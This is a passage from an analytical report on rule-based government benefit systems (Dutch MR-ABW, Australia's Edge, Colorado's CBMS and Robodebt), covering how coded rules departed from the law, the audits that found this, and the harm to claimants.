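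The two halves of the table are also hard to read together because Groothuis classed the same kind of defect differently in each. Both programs produced letters with missing reasons. Groothuis counted the 16 housing letters as errors on a fully supported task, but 11 of the social assistance letters as errors on a partly supported one, attributing them to gaps in the program's support. This is partly reasonable, because IHS wrote its letters alone, whereas MR-ABW wrote drafts for an officer to finish. But under this classification nearly all the errors in the housing study arose where support was complete, so Groothuis's general conclusion that errors arise especially where a system offers limited support rests on the 30 social assistance files.

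Together, the two studies support only the conclusion that the programs were dependable at calculation but not at giving reasons. The lower error figures for housing benefit do not show that full automation is safer than decision support, because IHS applied a closed statute and MR-ABW did not.

Groothuis recommended that agencies keep control of the parts of the law that a system does not cover by studying complaints and case law, correcting the software or its instructions accordingly, and training users about the risk of relying on it too much. But complaints are a poor way to find letters with missing steps, because a claimant who receives one has little basis for telling whether the decision is wrong. In the file check, someone with legal training found the faulty ones by reading a random selection of letters, and an agency could do the same every year.

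### Tessec, which nobody bought

Before MR-ABW, developers had built another expert system for Dutch social assistance, Tessec, in the 1980s. Svensson (2002), who also worked with Groothuis on the MR-ABW study, recounts that several evaluations found Tessec could improve decisions under the General Assistance Act. Municipalities still did not adopt it, and its development stopped. About a decade later a new series of products, the MR systems, came on the market. They did the same work and in Svensson's judgement were very similar to Tessec, but they came into wide use.

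If the two products were so alike, the quality of their advice cannot explain why one failed and the other spread. Svensson argues that attitudes to the role of legislation had changed during the 1990s, making municipalities readier to accept legal expert systems. A companion chapter, Svensson (2002), in *The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making*, names more specific factors: the role of national regulation, the professional status of the officials, and the closer scrutiny that their offices faced. Presumably staff who see their job as applying national rules have more use for a rulebase than staff who see themselves as professionals fitting help to each family.

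Some of the record supports this. One stated aim of the 1995 Act was to simplify and clarify the rules, and scrutiny was close by the end of the decade. In April 2000 the Dutch parliament's social affairs committee (vaste commissie voor Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid) met the minister to discuss the first evaluation of the Act, a national audit office report on the supervision of municipalities, and another on how effectively municipalities controlled access to benefits and fought abuse, according to its *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2000). But MR-ABW was already in daily use by then, so the meeting is evidence of close scrutiny, not that scrutiny influenced purchases. The Act also aimed to strengthen the municipalities' own responsibility and kept the duty to fit assistance to the person, so it did not move only towards uniform rules.

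There are more mundane explanations. *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice* (Timmer and Rietveld, 2019) reviews the legal expert systems that Dutch universities and others launched in the 1980s and 1990s. Most disappointed their makers. Upkeep was complex and expensive, developers had paid too little attention to what users needed, and most legal information still existed only on paper. By the late 1990s, office workers had computers on their desks, and a commercial supplier with many municipal customers could spread the cost of updates among them.

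Ivar Timmer and Rachel Rietveld also interviewed 15 people with experience of such systems. Some said that legal professionals avoided a system unless it saved them time, and kept using their word processors. They were describing company and government legal departments, but the same may be true of benefits offices. MR-ABW drafted the report and the letter so that officers didn't have to write them. This may have helped to sell it to municipalities, but it was also behind most of the errors that Groothuis found, because the inadequate reasons and the unweighed sanctions both reached claimants through the draft text.

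These explanations are compatible, and comparing two products a decade apart cannot separate them, because attitudes, equipment, suppliers and the Act itself all changed in between. A better test would compare municipalities that bought an MR system with those that declined one in the same year. The history does show that a system's quality does not always determine whether it is adopted. Tessec had good test results and no customers, while MR-ABW was in use in a fifth of municipalities before anyone had published a check of its files.

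### From statute to software

MR-ABW's treatment of sanctions also raises the question of who decides which parts of a statute a program will cover. Two Dutch researchers addressed this question in 1997, arguing that automated systems for enforcing legislation themselves regulate the behaviour of both the officials who use them and the citizens whose cases they process, mainly by standardising it. They traced many of the problems in practice to the way agencies organised development, including when they built a system relative to the law it was meant to enforce. Nobody properly monitored the development process. They wanted legal procedures to ensure that the finished system was correct, a role for the legislator in building it, and an assessment of its likely regulating effects before it was used.

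Twenty years later this was still not normal practice. Timmer and Rietveld summarise a 2018 study by Mariette Lokin of systems at the Dutch tax authority and immigration service. Lokin found that designers often built the rules from models that were not based on a direct analysis of the legislation, and that the people who drafted the laws had little or no contact with the people who programmed them. A duty such as weighing a claimant's circumstances can be lost when a law is turned into a program, without anyone deciding to remove it.

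Timmer and Rietveld also describe research by Marlies van Eck on decisions in which one agency's program takes its data from another's. Citizens could find it hard to correct a wrong entry, and several agencies might treat it as true until it was corrected. The unchecked data in three of the housing files would be a more serious fault when agencies share data this way, because any error would spread beyond one file. Timmer and Rietveld still found "a remarkable dearth of research" on systems that Dutch agencies had relied on for decades.

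Dutch municipalities still use rulebases for social assistance. One municipality describes a product shared by about 80 municipalities in its June 2024 entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Social Domain*. The product takes officers through questions and answers and, according to the entry, generates a "legally correct and complete decision and report". Another municipality, in an entry for the same product dated September 2025 in the register, reasons that the risks are small because officers can always depart from the system's suggestions. The officers in Groothuis's study could also depart from the system's suggestions. Neither entry gives an error rate.

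## Edge: the Australian family payments system abandoned in 2003

Edge was an Australian expert system for family payments. It reached only 28 of Centrelink's roughly 320 offices before the government abandoned it, but it is much better documented than the Dutch systems, which ran for years with little outside scrutiny. The main source is the Australian National Audit Office's *The Edge Project* (2005), for which auditors examined the contract, committee minutes and test reports.

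Two agencies shared responsibility for Edge. The Department of Family and Community Services made the policy and had to ensure that the rules matched the law, while Centrelink processed the claims. SoftLaw, which had already succeeded with veterans' compensation, supplied the software and helped write the rules.

### Eight thousand rules and an older system

The legislation, policy and office procedures for family payments contained an estimated 8,000 rules, more than any officer could know in detail. Edge was meant to guide an officer through an interview with a parent and then work out the entitlement. The 1999 business case included predicted savings of at least A$27.8 million a year, partly from less staff training and fewer repeat contacts, but no way to measure whether the project had succeeded.

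Edge could not make payments itself. The Income Security Integrated System (ISIS), a set of mainframe programs that Centrelink had been extending for about ten years, held the customer records and handled payments. To process a claim, Edge had to fetch the family's record from ISIS, calculate the entitlement and send the result back in a form ISIS could accept.

The two systems stored facts differently. Edge often held a yes or no for a particular subsection of the Act, whereas ISIS held three-character codes that staff typed onto screens. ISIS also needed details that are not in the legislation, such as a bank account. The project team had to write translations between the two, and found child maintenance especially complex. Centrelink was still developing the connecting software, and each change to it required a change to Edge.

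The business case had rated the connection to the mainframe a high risk. It proposed monitoring the work closely and tying SoftLaw's payments to what SoftLaw delivered. That was unlikely to help, because Centrelink was responsible for making the connection.

Running both systems was also expensive. Centrelink could not switch off the family payments part of ISIS until Edge could handle every kind of family transaction. Until then, it had to maintain both systems, make each rule change twice and check that the results still matched.

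### From contract to cancellation

Centrelink signed the contract in February 2000. SoftLaw and the project team finished the rulebase and a stand-alone version by April 2001. The roll-out of the connected version was due to begin that September but started only in July 2002. In the first four offices, staff dealt with 545 claims in four weeks. They completed 207 entirely in Edge. They did another 215 entirely in ISIS because Edge did not yet cover those families' records. The rest needed work in both systems or were waiting for missing information.

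In October 2002 the project team forecast that Edge would handle 90 per cent of customers with the December release and 95 per cent with the March 2003 release (the auditors' summary gives 90 per cent for March). In February 2003 the committee overseeing the roll-out heard that Edge covered about 93 per cent of claims. Centrelink paused the roll-out and had two offices try Edge first on every claim for four weeks. Those offices could complete fewer than half of the claims in Edge.

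| Test | Claims | Fully processed in Edge |
|---|---|---|
| First four offices, July–August 2002 | 545 | 38% |
| Two offices told to try Edge first, February–March 2003 | 363 | 48.5% |
| Usability laboratory, July 2003 | 72 | 68.1% |
| Usability exercise, September 2003 | not stated | 88.6% |

The last figure makes Edge look better than it was, because some of those claims needed two or three attempts, and three of the four officers who took part said the claims were simpler than their usual work.

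Officers could not count on Edge to finish a claim, so many went straight to ISIS. In a survey of 17 staff in February 2003, seven had stopped using Edge altogether, and most said a basic claim took five to ten minutes in ISIS and more than twenty in Edge. Centrelink had to pay 85 per cent of claims within 21 days, and Edge's slowness made that harder. The department told the auditors that it would gladly have relaxed the target for greater accuracy, but the auditors found no evidence that it had told Centrelink or the officers so.

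The two agencies ended the project in November 2003, after a review led by an outside consultant and a month before the last release was due under the contract. The project had cost about $64.4 million in under four years, compared with an original estimate of $59.3million over seven. It had produced none of the predicted savings, although Centrelink reused about half of the software it had built for Edge.

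Earlier warnings had no clear recipient. The two agencies never agreed how to share the costs, and their joint steering committee did not meet in full after November 2001. At a hearing for the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *Review of Auditor-General's reports tabled between 18 January and 18 April 2005* (2005), John Wadeson, Centrelink's chief information officer, described the project manager as "reporting into a bit of a void".

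### Changing law and changing policy

Family payments had been fairly stable when the agencies chose them for the project in 1998. New legislation in 1999 created a different scheme, which started in July 2000, four months after work on Edge began. The auditors counted about 70 legal changes during the project. Their timeline shows 31 in 2000, 21 in 2001, 4 in 2002 and 15 in 2003.

SoftLaw and the agencies also made 129 formal changes to the contract, and the number of items to deliver rose from 205 to 365. Changes in the law explain little of this growth, since the items for developing the rulebase rose only from 24 to 27. Those for the connected version rose from 13 to 66.

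Surend Dayal, by then SoftLaw's chief executive, told the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit that the team had built the rulebase quickly and that it "was maintained quite successfully". Dayal had an interest in saying so, but the contract figures are consistent with this account. An evaluation of the first connected pilot also found no legal or policy errors in Edge, though the pilot covered only 84 claims, from families with simple circumstances.

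The most disruptive change, More Choice for Families, required no legislation. Under the 2000 scheme, Centrelink paid families according to their own estimates of their income for the year, then compared the estimates with their actual income after the year ended. Officials had expected to overpay 5 per cent of families, but Centrelink overpaid about a third. In September 2002 the government therefore announced More Choice, which allowed families who had been overpaid because their circumstances changed to choose a different rate for the rest of the year, to limit their debt.

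If a parent starts a better-paid job in December, an officer now has to revise the income estimate, work out how much the family has already received above its entitlement and offer a new rate for the remaining months. If the job ends in March, the officer has to do it again. Edge's designers had planned for one thorough interview and little contact afterwards. According to the auditors, the new policy required continuous adjustment of the rulebase, which the design did not allow for. The policy came in 2002, the year with the fewest legal changes, so the number of amendments is a poor guide to how much maintenance a rulebase will need.

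The agencies could have foreseen part of this. The auditors pointed out that the agencies knew about the yearly income comparison before they signed the contract. Centrelink replied that nobody had expected so many overpayments, and that the scale became clear only in June 2002. Both can be true, since a designer can know a rule and still misjudge how much work it will create.

The department had also wanted its policy staff to use the rulebase to test proposed changes. SoftLaw delivered a $650,000 tool for this in May 2002, but the rules proved too complex for policy staff to work with directly. At the veterans' department, by contrast, specialists who were not programmers had updated the rules themselves. Edge shows that even rules written in near-ordinary English may be too intricate for the people who make the policy.

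### Two comparisons of accuracy

The main evidence that Edge would reduce mistakes came from a comparison Centrelink made in November and December 2001. Staff checked 617 claims that officers had processed in ISIS. They reported errors in 430, or 70 per cent, and judged that Edge could have prevented the errors in 319 of those, or 74 per cent. In late 2002 the project team was still using these figures to justify the project.

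Many of the errors, such as missing contact details and missing paperwork, had nothing to do with the amount paid. The checkers measured four overpayments, the largest $321.16, and thought another 13 likely. They also identified 12 underpayments and thought another 24 likely. If all 53 were real and in separate claims, they would affect about 9 per cent of the sample. The checkers warned that blank answers on the forms might have caused other payment errors.

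The auditors also objected that the 74 per cent figure was based on a finished version of Edge, which never existed. At the time, Edge could not process about half of all claims. Some of the people doing the checking came from the Edge project, and the auditors thought the exercise might have been biased in Edge's favour.

Centrelink later distanced itself from the result too, saying that the check was done before it and the department had agreed on definitions of accuracy. Those definitions separated errors that mattered from those that did not, and tested whether the right person had received the right payment at the right rate from the right date. Centrelink said that, by that standard, more than 95 per cent of payments in its random samples had been correct in every quarter since July 2002.

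A second comparison, in March 2003, used the new standard. A separate unit managed the comparison to keep it impartial. Staff reprocessed at least 200 claims in Edge that officers had already processed in ISIS, and found no significant difference in correctness.

The second comparison is more trustworthy, but it does not show that the first was simply wrong. In the meantime, Centrelink had changed its definition of an error and worked to reduce errors, and either could explain the different result. The sample was also small. If 5 per cent of the claims were wrong, 200 claims would contain about ten errors, and Edge could have halved them without the difference being clearly distinguishable from chance. Rerunning old claims also gave Edge little opportunity to prompt parents for facts missing from the form, which was what its designers had most wanted it to do.

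### Mistakes that Edge exposed in the mainframe

The rulebase had the unplanned benefit of providing a check on ISIS. SoftLaw and the agencies had written the rules directly from the legislation, so when Edge and ISIS gave different answers for the same family, the mistake might be in ISIS. The auditors thought this was possibly the first time anyone had been able to check ISIS against an independent system.

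The department gave the auditors a list of 17 differences where ISIS might be at fault. For example, ISIS sometimes miscalculated child maintenance income, an error Centrelink corrected in December 2003, a month after cancelling Edge. ISIS also used a 364-day year for families who reported their rent by the month. Centrelink defended this, saying it avoided anomalous results for customers and affected few people.

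Centrelink said it had fixed four of the 17. It said the other 13 did not affect entitlements, already had a manual workaround, or matched requirements that the department had approved. The last defence is weak because approved requirements record what officials told programmers to build, which may not be what the Act says.

Running two systems side by side shows where they disagree, but someone still has to read the law to find out which is right. The Edge team also had a reason to avoid disagreements, because it needed ISIS to accept Edge's results. Its 2002 review said coverage depended partly on "ensuring compatibility" with ISIS. The auditors took this to mean that the team kept some claims out of Edge because the two systems would have given different results, which left those claims with ISIS whether or not it was right.

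iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules in core ISIS* describes a later error, in the age pension, that entered ISIS with an update in June 2010 and went undetected for a long time. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink's payments, had no process for calculating pensions independently and trained staff to trust the system's figures. Edge covered family payments and would not have caught this error, but a similar second calculation for pensions might have.

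### Was the expert system to blame?

The auditors blamed the failure on Centrelink's difficulty in connecting Edge to its existing computers, along with poor governance and changing business needs, rather than on "any inherent defects in expert systems". Much of the record supports them. The rulebase was ready more than a year before the roll-out began, and work on the rules grew much less than work on the connection.

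But this understates how much the problem came from using an expert system. Centrelink called the translation problem "peculiar to expert systems" that exchange data with systems whose definitions they do not control. A rulebase written closely from a statute needs facts in the statute's terms, and an older payment system may never have stored them that way. Other agencies that connect such a rulebase to old records can expect similar trouble.

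The interview design was a second weakness. Edge chose each question based on the previous answers, which works well when the claimant is present, but most families ended up claiming by post or telephone. An officer copying from a form needs the questions in the form's order, so the team built fixed sequences and lost much of the benefit of the expert system. To make Edge faster, the project also set out to remove 19 areas of questioning, which would have made the interviews somewhat less complete, even though their completeness was supposed to justify the slower process.

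### The entitlement calculation engine

In 2019 the government tried again to replace part of ISIS, this time with Infosys as the supplier and software from Pega. The new entitlement calculation engine was meant to determine who qualified for welfare payments and how much they should get. From November 2022 it ran in "shadow mode" on age pension claims, repeating calculations that ISIS was still doing. This was safer than Edge's arrangement because officers did not have to guess which system could finish a claim.

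The engine had processed only 784 claims by late June 2023, according to iTnews' *Centrelink's scrapped $191m ECE had processed just 784 claims*. A month later the government wrote it off after spending A$191 million. iTnews' *Gov writes off Centrelink calculation engine project after $191m spent* quoted Bill Shorten, the minister responsible, as saying there was "nothing to show for it". In September iTnews reported that the engine had taken minutes to do what the existing system did in seconds.

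A second failure with a different supplier supports the auditors' view that the older system was a large part of Edge's problem, but only weakly, because an engine that slow had a serious fault of its own. Still, anyone replacing ISIS has to reproduce its correct results and explain every difference, and the later age pension audit found no document listing ISIS's business rules.

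## The Colorado benefits system: wrong rules in the code

Too few offices used Edge for a mistake in its rules to harm many families. Colorado switched the whole state to the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) in September 2004, after a trial of only twenty days in a few counties. County workers used CBMS to decide claims for Medicaid (publicly funded health care for people on low incomes), food stamps and cash assistance. Hundreds of its rules misstated the law. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Keats Citron used CBMS as her main example to argue that programmers who translate benefit law into code end up making law themselves.

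### Who wrote the rules and who checked them

Programmers employed by two state departments wrote the rulebase as decision tables, which match combinations of facts to results. A contractor, EDS, built the engine that applies the tables. A county worker enters the facts of a case, and CBMS recommends a decision and an amount. The system is nominally decision support, because the worker reviews the recommendation and issues the decision.

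According to Citron, EDS did not test the tables for policy errors before the launch. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system in May 2005 and found 175 defects in the Medicaid rules alone. It attributed wrong rules partly to programmers who had misinterpreted policy. Colorado's tables depended on people who knew programming better than Medicaid, whereas benefit specialists kept the Australian veterans' rulebase up to date.

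The designers also chose not to include a trace of how CBMS reached each decision. Citron illustrates the problem with an invented case. A woman of sixty loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then sleeps on the street. Federal law counts people as homeless while they stay temporarily in someone else's home, for up to 90 days, and homeless people can get more food stamps. CBMS classifies her as not homeless. The worker may have recorded the stay wrongly, or the tables may exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives. The result may also depend on whether the worker classed her as a "beggar", a question in CBMS that no federal or state policy called for. Without a trace, neither the woman nor the worker can tell which of these explains the decision.

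### More than nine hundred corrections

Citron asked the state for the decision tables and any notes behind them, and received only the release notes, which list corrections. From these she counted more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. Four of them show how the code departed from the law:

| What CBMS did | What the law provided | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Refused Medicaid to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | Federal regulations did not allow this ground for refusal | February 2005 |
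| Gave food stamps to college students who worked less than 20 hours a week | Federal law required them to work 20 hours | July 2005 |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | Under Colorado law, a drug conviction counted only if the court had found misuse of food stamps | February 2007 |
| Applied income and asset limits to Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer | Neither federal nor state law authorised those limits | March 2007 |

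Each coding mistake was small: the programmers had added a condition to a rule of the form "A if B and C", or left one out. The consequences for claimants were much larger, and the state could be slow to correct a fault even after it became public. The *Denver Post* reported the cancer patients' problem in May 2005, almost two years before the state fixed it.

The figure of 900 includes only the rules that somebody had noticed and corrected, so it misses any that were still wrong. It also counts a rule that affected one unusual household the same as one that affected thousands. Nobody can turn it into an error rate without the total number of rules in the tables.

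The number of people affected is even less certain. Citron wrote that CBMS made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, citing a newspaper report of up to 11,000 errors a month. That rate would give about 350,000 errors over the whole period, but this is an upper limit. One family could also have had several errors, and the figure does not separate errors caused by wrong rules from those with other causes.

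County workers noticed many of the errors but had no power to change the rules. They entered fictitious data to get round the errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. This is some evidence against Citron's view that workers trust a computer's answer too readily to be much of a safeguard, which she based mainly on research in other fields, such as aviation.

### Translation as hidden rulemaking

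American agencies normally have to make rules through "notice and comment". An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and then issues the final rule with a response and its reasons. Decisions about individuals follow a separate procedure, which entitles the person to notice of the grounds and a chance to be heard. Citron argues that CBMS made rules and decided individual cases at the same time, without satisfying either procedure.

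Citron's argument about rulemaking starts from the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which defines a rule broadly enough to include any general statement that implements or interprets law for future cases. A coded income limit for cancer patients fits that definition, since it applies to every such patient from the day it goes live. Citron argues that this holds even if nobody at the agency intended a new rule, because courts look at what an agency does. In one case, a federal appeals court held that an agency had adopted a rule because it had followed a supposedly non-binding policy in about 292 of 300 cases. CBMS applied its wrong rules more consistently than that, and the public could not comment on the tables because the state did not publish them.

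Consultation works better for some rules than for others. It could not have made the cancer limits lawful, because a state agency cannot override a federal statute. The same is true of any coded rule with no legal basis, including the one behind Australia's later Robodebt scheme. Citron accepts that plain programming mistakes need correction, not a rulemaking procedure. The "beggar" question is a better case for consultation, because somebody had to decide what to ask about homelessness, and the agency never put that choice to the public. Programmers make many such choices wherever a statute is silent or vague, and so would a language model that drafted rules from the same statute.

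Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, wrote that programmers usually embedded wrong rules through mistake or inattention. They also described the 900 rules as never having gone through notice and comment, whereas Citron had originally called them incorrect. The two descriptions support different remedies, and Citron's original description is closer to what release notes can show. Their larger claim is that legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise, so an agency that cannot explain its own software weakens the case for its having that power.

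Citron also argues that courts should count the benefit to later claimants when they decide whether a hearing should include an expert's examination of the code. American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government. Paying the expert would usually cost far more than one family's food stamps, so a court would probably refuse. But if the expert finds a wrong rule, the state can correct it for every later claimant at almost no extra cost. Whether the expense is worthwhile then depends on how likely the rules are to be wrong, and in Colorado, more than 900 corrections in under three years gave fair reason to suspect that they were.

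Citron called her remedies "technological due process". Agencies would keep a record of how the system reached each decision, publish the code, and train hearing officers not to assume that the computer is right. Independent policy experts would write test cases with known correct answers, and the agency would run them before launch and again whenever the policy changed. The test cases address the Colorado failure most directly, because a single case of a cancer patient with savings would have exposed the unlawful limit before the system applied it to real patients.

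### What the older arrangement got wrong

Before CBMS, claimants also faced rules that no one had published. Citron cites the political scientist Evelyn Brodkin, who studied how front-line welfare staff make their own policy when the official policy is ambiguous or contradictory. Colorado has 64 counties, each with its own workers and habits. An office that wrongly refused pregnant women in 2003 would have left no release note, so nobody could have counted such mistakes the way Citron counted the errors in the 2005 code.

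A local habit, however, affects only one office's claimants, and their advisers may notice that the next county does things differently. A wrong rule in CBMS applied in all 64 counties, so advisers could not detect it by comparing them. The state could correct the rule everywhere with one change, but only if someone identified it.

The best before-and-after comparison is for food stamps. About 2.93 per cent of decisions were wrong before CBMS launched and 7.42 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48 per cent. Citron took these figures from a newspaper report of a state audit. They are evidence against the view that CBMS merely made old errors visible, but we can't tell from them how much of the rise came from wrong rules and how much from staff struggling with new screens and a hurried changeover.

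State auditors also found at least one error in 72 per cent of a sample of food stamp applications and 41 per cent of a sample of Medicaid cases in 2006. There are no comparable samples from before 2004. The percentages count cases with any error, as Centrelink's first check of its family payments did, so they are weak evidence of how many people received the wrong benefit.

### Lawsuits and repayments

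The Colorado Center on Law and Policy, an antipoverty group, brought a class action for residents whose applications the state had delayed, whose benefits it had wrongly cut, or who had not received proper notice. The case was still running in 2007.

The federal government, which pays for food stamps, demanded repayment of duplicate and wrongly restored benefits. In April 2007 an appeal reduced a federal claim of $11.16 million to $10.86 million. Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), in a case study based largely on interviews with senior Colorado officials, puts the state's repayment in 2008 at $9.4 million, probably for the same debt. In 2017 officials flagged more than $43 million in improper Medicaid payments, which the case study attributes to system defects. Colorado did not necessarily have to repay that full amount.

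### Letters, records and screens

Later complaints about CBMS were more about its letters than its eligibility rules. The letters had been poor from the start, and in 2005 one family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. For *Medicaid Client Correspondence* (2020), the Colorado Office of the State Auditor read 100 of the more than one million letters that the state sent in the last three months of 2019 and found problems in 67. The auditors chose 25 letters from each of four types, so 67% is not an estimate of the rate for all letters.

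One of the few faults here that came from misreading the law concerned proof of identity and citizenship. Federal regulations give a claimant 90 days from receiving the request, and treat the letter as received five days after its date, which makes 95 days in total. The programmers had coded this incorrectly, so a letter dated 2 October 2019 set a deadline of 1 January 2020 instead of 5 January.

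The most common fault was a missing county telephone or fax number, which affected forty letters because nobody had filled in that county's details. For other letters, CBMS held the right information but printed something else. One gave a claimant's earnings from 2015 and omitted current wages that had been on file since 2018. Another, sent in December 2019, gave a deadline of September 2011 for providing details. Caseworkers also made mistakes, such as typing instructions in English in a letter to a Spanish speaker.

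The department had been improving its standard templates, and the auditors found them reasonably clear. Most of the errors were in the parts that CBMS or a caseworker filled in for each claimant, which the department did not routinely check. As with the Dutch housing letters, finding the errors required reading the letters that people received.

*Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System*, a December 2025 brief from the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, reports that a second audit in 2023 found problems in 90 per cent of the letters examined. Of the people refused benefits for not supplying information, more than 85 per cent had never learned what information the state wanted. The group has campaigned and litigated over CBMS for two decades and wants it replaced, but its figures for 2020 match the earlier audit.

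It also reports wrongful terminations. During the pandemic, states had to keep people on Medicaid. After that requirement ended, most Coloradans who lost coverage did so for procedural reasons, without a finding that they were ineligible. Some may have been ineligible anyway, but the Colorado Center on Law and Policy says that many had sent in their documents and that CBMS failed to record them, or failed to keep people enrolled while counties finished the work. These people could lose coverage even if every eligibility rule in the tables was correct.

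Slow screens cause a different kind of harm, mainly delay. Workers click through more than 50 screens for one food stamp application, by the group's count. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality puts the number at 80 for a moderately complex application and adds that workers copy data between screens by hand, which invites mistakes. In the 2022 fiscal year, Colorado had the fifth-lowest rate of timely food stamp decisions of any state.

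### Twenty years of repairs

Colorado struggled to find wrong rules, schedule the repairs, and make them without disturbing the other rules, even though changing one rule in a decision table should be quick. In 2024 the health department had a backlog of 57 CBMS projects. Deloitte, the maintenance contractor since 2018, estimated that they would take 175,500 to 250,000 hours of work. When a county worker found a fault that was keeping a woman with a high-risk pregnancy off benefits, the correction took at least two months.

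The contract gave Deloitte little reason to fix old faults. According to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, the state paid in full for work that missed its targets if Deloitte could attribute the failure to a "pre-existing condition" in CBMS. The contract cost the state $30 million to $50 million a year.

Repairs also made later repairs harder. Independent engineers who examined CBMS in 2025 found "spaghetti code" with years of layered quick fixes, so interconnected that even small changes were risky and expensive. Sergot and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with their nationality program. The workarounds probably made matters worse, because a false fact that gives the right answer under a wrong rule can give a wrong answer once someone corrects the rule.

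Colorado's officials concluded that rebuilding the system would be safer than repairing it and would cost about the same. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality reports an early estimate of $140 million to $190 million over three to four years for the rebuild. Updating CBMS for the 2025 federal benefit changes alone would have cost about $60 million. The builders of the new system cannot safely copy the old tables, or treat the old system's answers as correct when they test the new one. They need test cases worked out from the law, as Citron proposed in 2008. Her count of wrong rules ended in April 2007 and nobody has published one since, so it is unclear how many remain.

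The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1429* (2026) made it state policy to replace the benefits system. It calls for a system that the state owns and directs, built in separable parts on published open standards. Open standards make it easier to change suppliers, but they do not oblige the state to publish its benefit rules as code. The law also requires the departments to set up a process by September 2026 for reviewing error rates and their root causes, and to report yearly to the legislature's budget committee. By January 2027, a plan is due for reorganising how counties deliver benefits, including the technology they will need. From that month, the departments must publish performance figures on a public dashboard. These include how quickly counties decide claims, how many Medicaid applications they deny on procedural grounds and how many people appeal, but not how many decisions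 are correct.

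## Australian income support: Robodebt and the law change the system missed

Colorado's programmers misread benefit law in hundreds of small ways, whereas two Australian systems each failed mainly because of one rule. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated debts in a way the law had never allowed. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements, applied a lawful rule until Parliament amended it in April 2022, and then kept applying the old version.

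Robodebt matched tax records against benefit records and did a short calculation. The compliance framework runs on a large case-tracking system that counts missed requirements and triggers penalties. Neither was an expert system in the 1980s sense, because neither had a rulebase written from the statute or a trace that an officer could query. But both applied fixed rules to individual cases, so they raise the same problem of legal fidelity, which is how closely a system's output matches the law in force.

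### A year's income divided by 26

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, wanted to recover benefits paid as far back as the 2010–11 tax year to people who had under-reported their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the program took a person's employment income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If the result was higher than the earnings the person had reported for a fortnight on benefit, the department treated the difference as undeclared income and invited the person to prove otherwise. If the person did not, it demanded repayment.

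Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight.

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight | Benefit paid | Benefit due on the averaged figure |
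|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights, working | $2,000 | $1,000 | none claimed | none claimed |
| Last 13 fortnights, unemployed | $0 | $1,000 | $500 | $50 |

The program calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the last 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,850, but she owes nothing. Her tax record and all her reports are correct, but the averaging has moved half her wages into months when she had no job. The average also understates her earnings in the months she worked, but she claimed no income support then, so no credit offsets the false debt.

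Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight. Fewer than one in ten of the department's clients had such stable earnings, according to departmental data cited in *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026). Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law, had ruled against Robodebt debts as a tribunal member.

The averaging rule had no legal basis because the Social Security Act 1991 required the department to use a person's actual income in each fortnight, and an annual average does not establish that figure. Carney also finds that the department made recipients disprove debts it should have had to prove, and that it applied the wrong standard of proof. An officer who followed the averaging rule perfectly would have produced the same unlawful debts as the program.

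### Why it lasted four years

Before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had advised that using averages to decide entitlement was unlawful. The royal commission into Robodebt later found that the proposal put to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

Automation then removed most of the human work that had limited the number of debts. By Carney's account, staff had been raising about 20,000 debts a year, and at its peak the scheme raised 20,000 a week. The department steered people to a website instead of its staff, and at one stage left its telephone number off debt notices. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023), in *Robodebt*, describe how the system automated the inference, the decision and the action that followed. More than a million people received letters, most of them generated automatically.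 An officer who examined the invented woman's case might have noticed that she had lost her job halfway through the year.

Outside checks failed too. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The official was one of two people it found had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, out of six the royal commission had referred. The other had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015.

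Tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous first-tier decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Those decisions were not public, and Carney writes that the department deliberately avoided appealing them to the level where they would have become public. Only about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. The program could therefore keep applying averaging to everyone else after a claimant won.

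The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, shortly after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method did not comply with the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found the scheme flawed from the outset and made 57 recommendations in its July report. The method broke the Act's rules for calculating income, often gave wrong results and caused real suffering. Witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm.

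In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Clarke and colleagues quote the commission's totals of A$746 million refunded to about 381,000 people and A$1.751 billion in supposed debts written off, but Carney says the larger figure covers both refunds and write-offs. A second settlement in 2025 cost another A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Counts of the people affected range from 433,000 to 526,000.

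### "Must" becomes "may"

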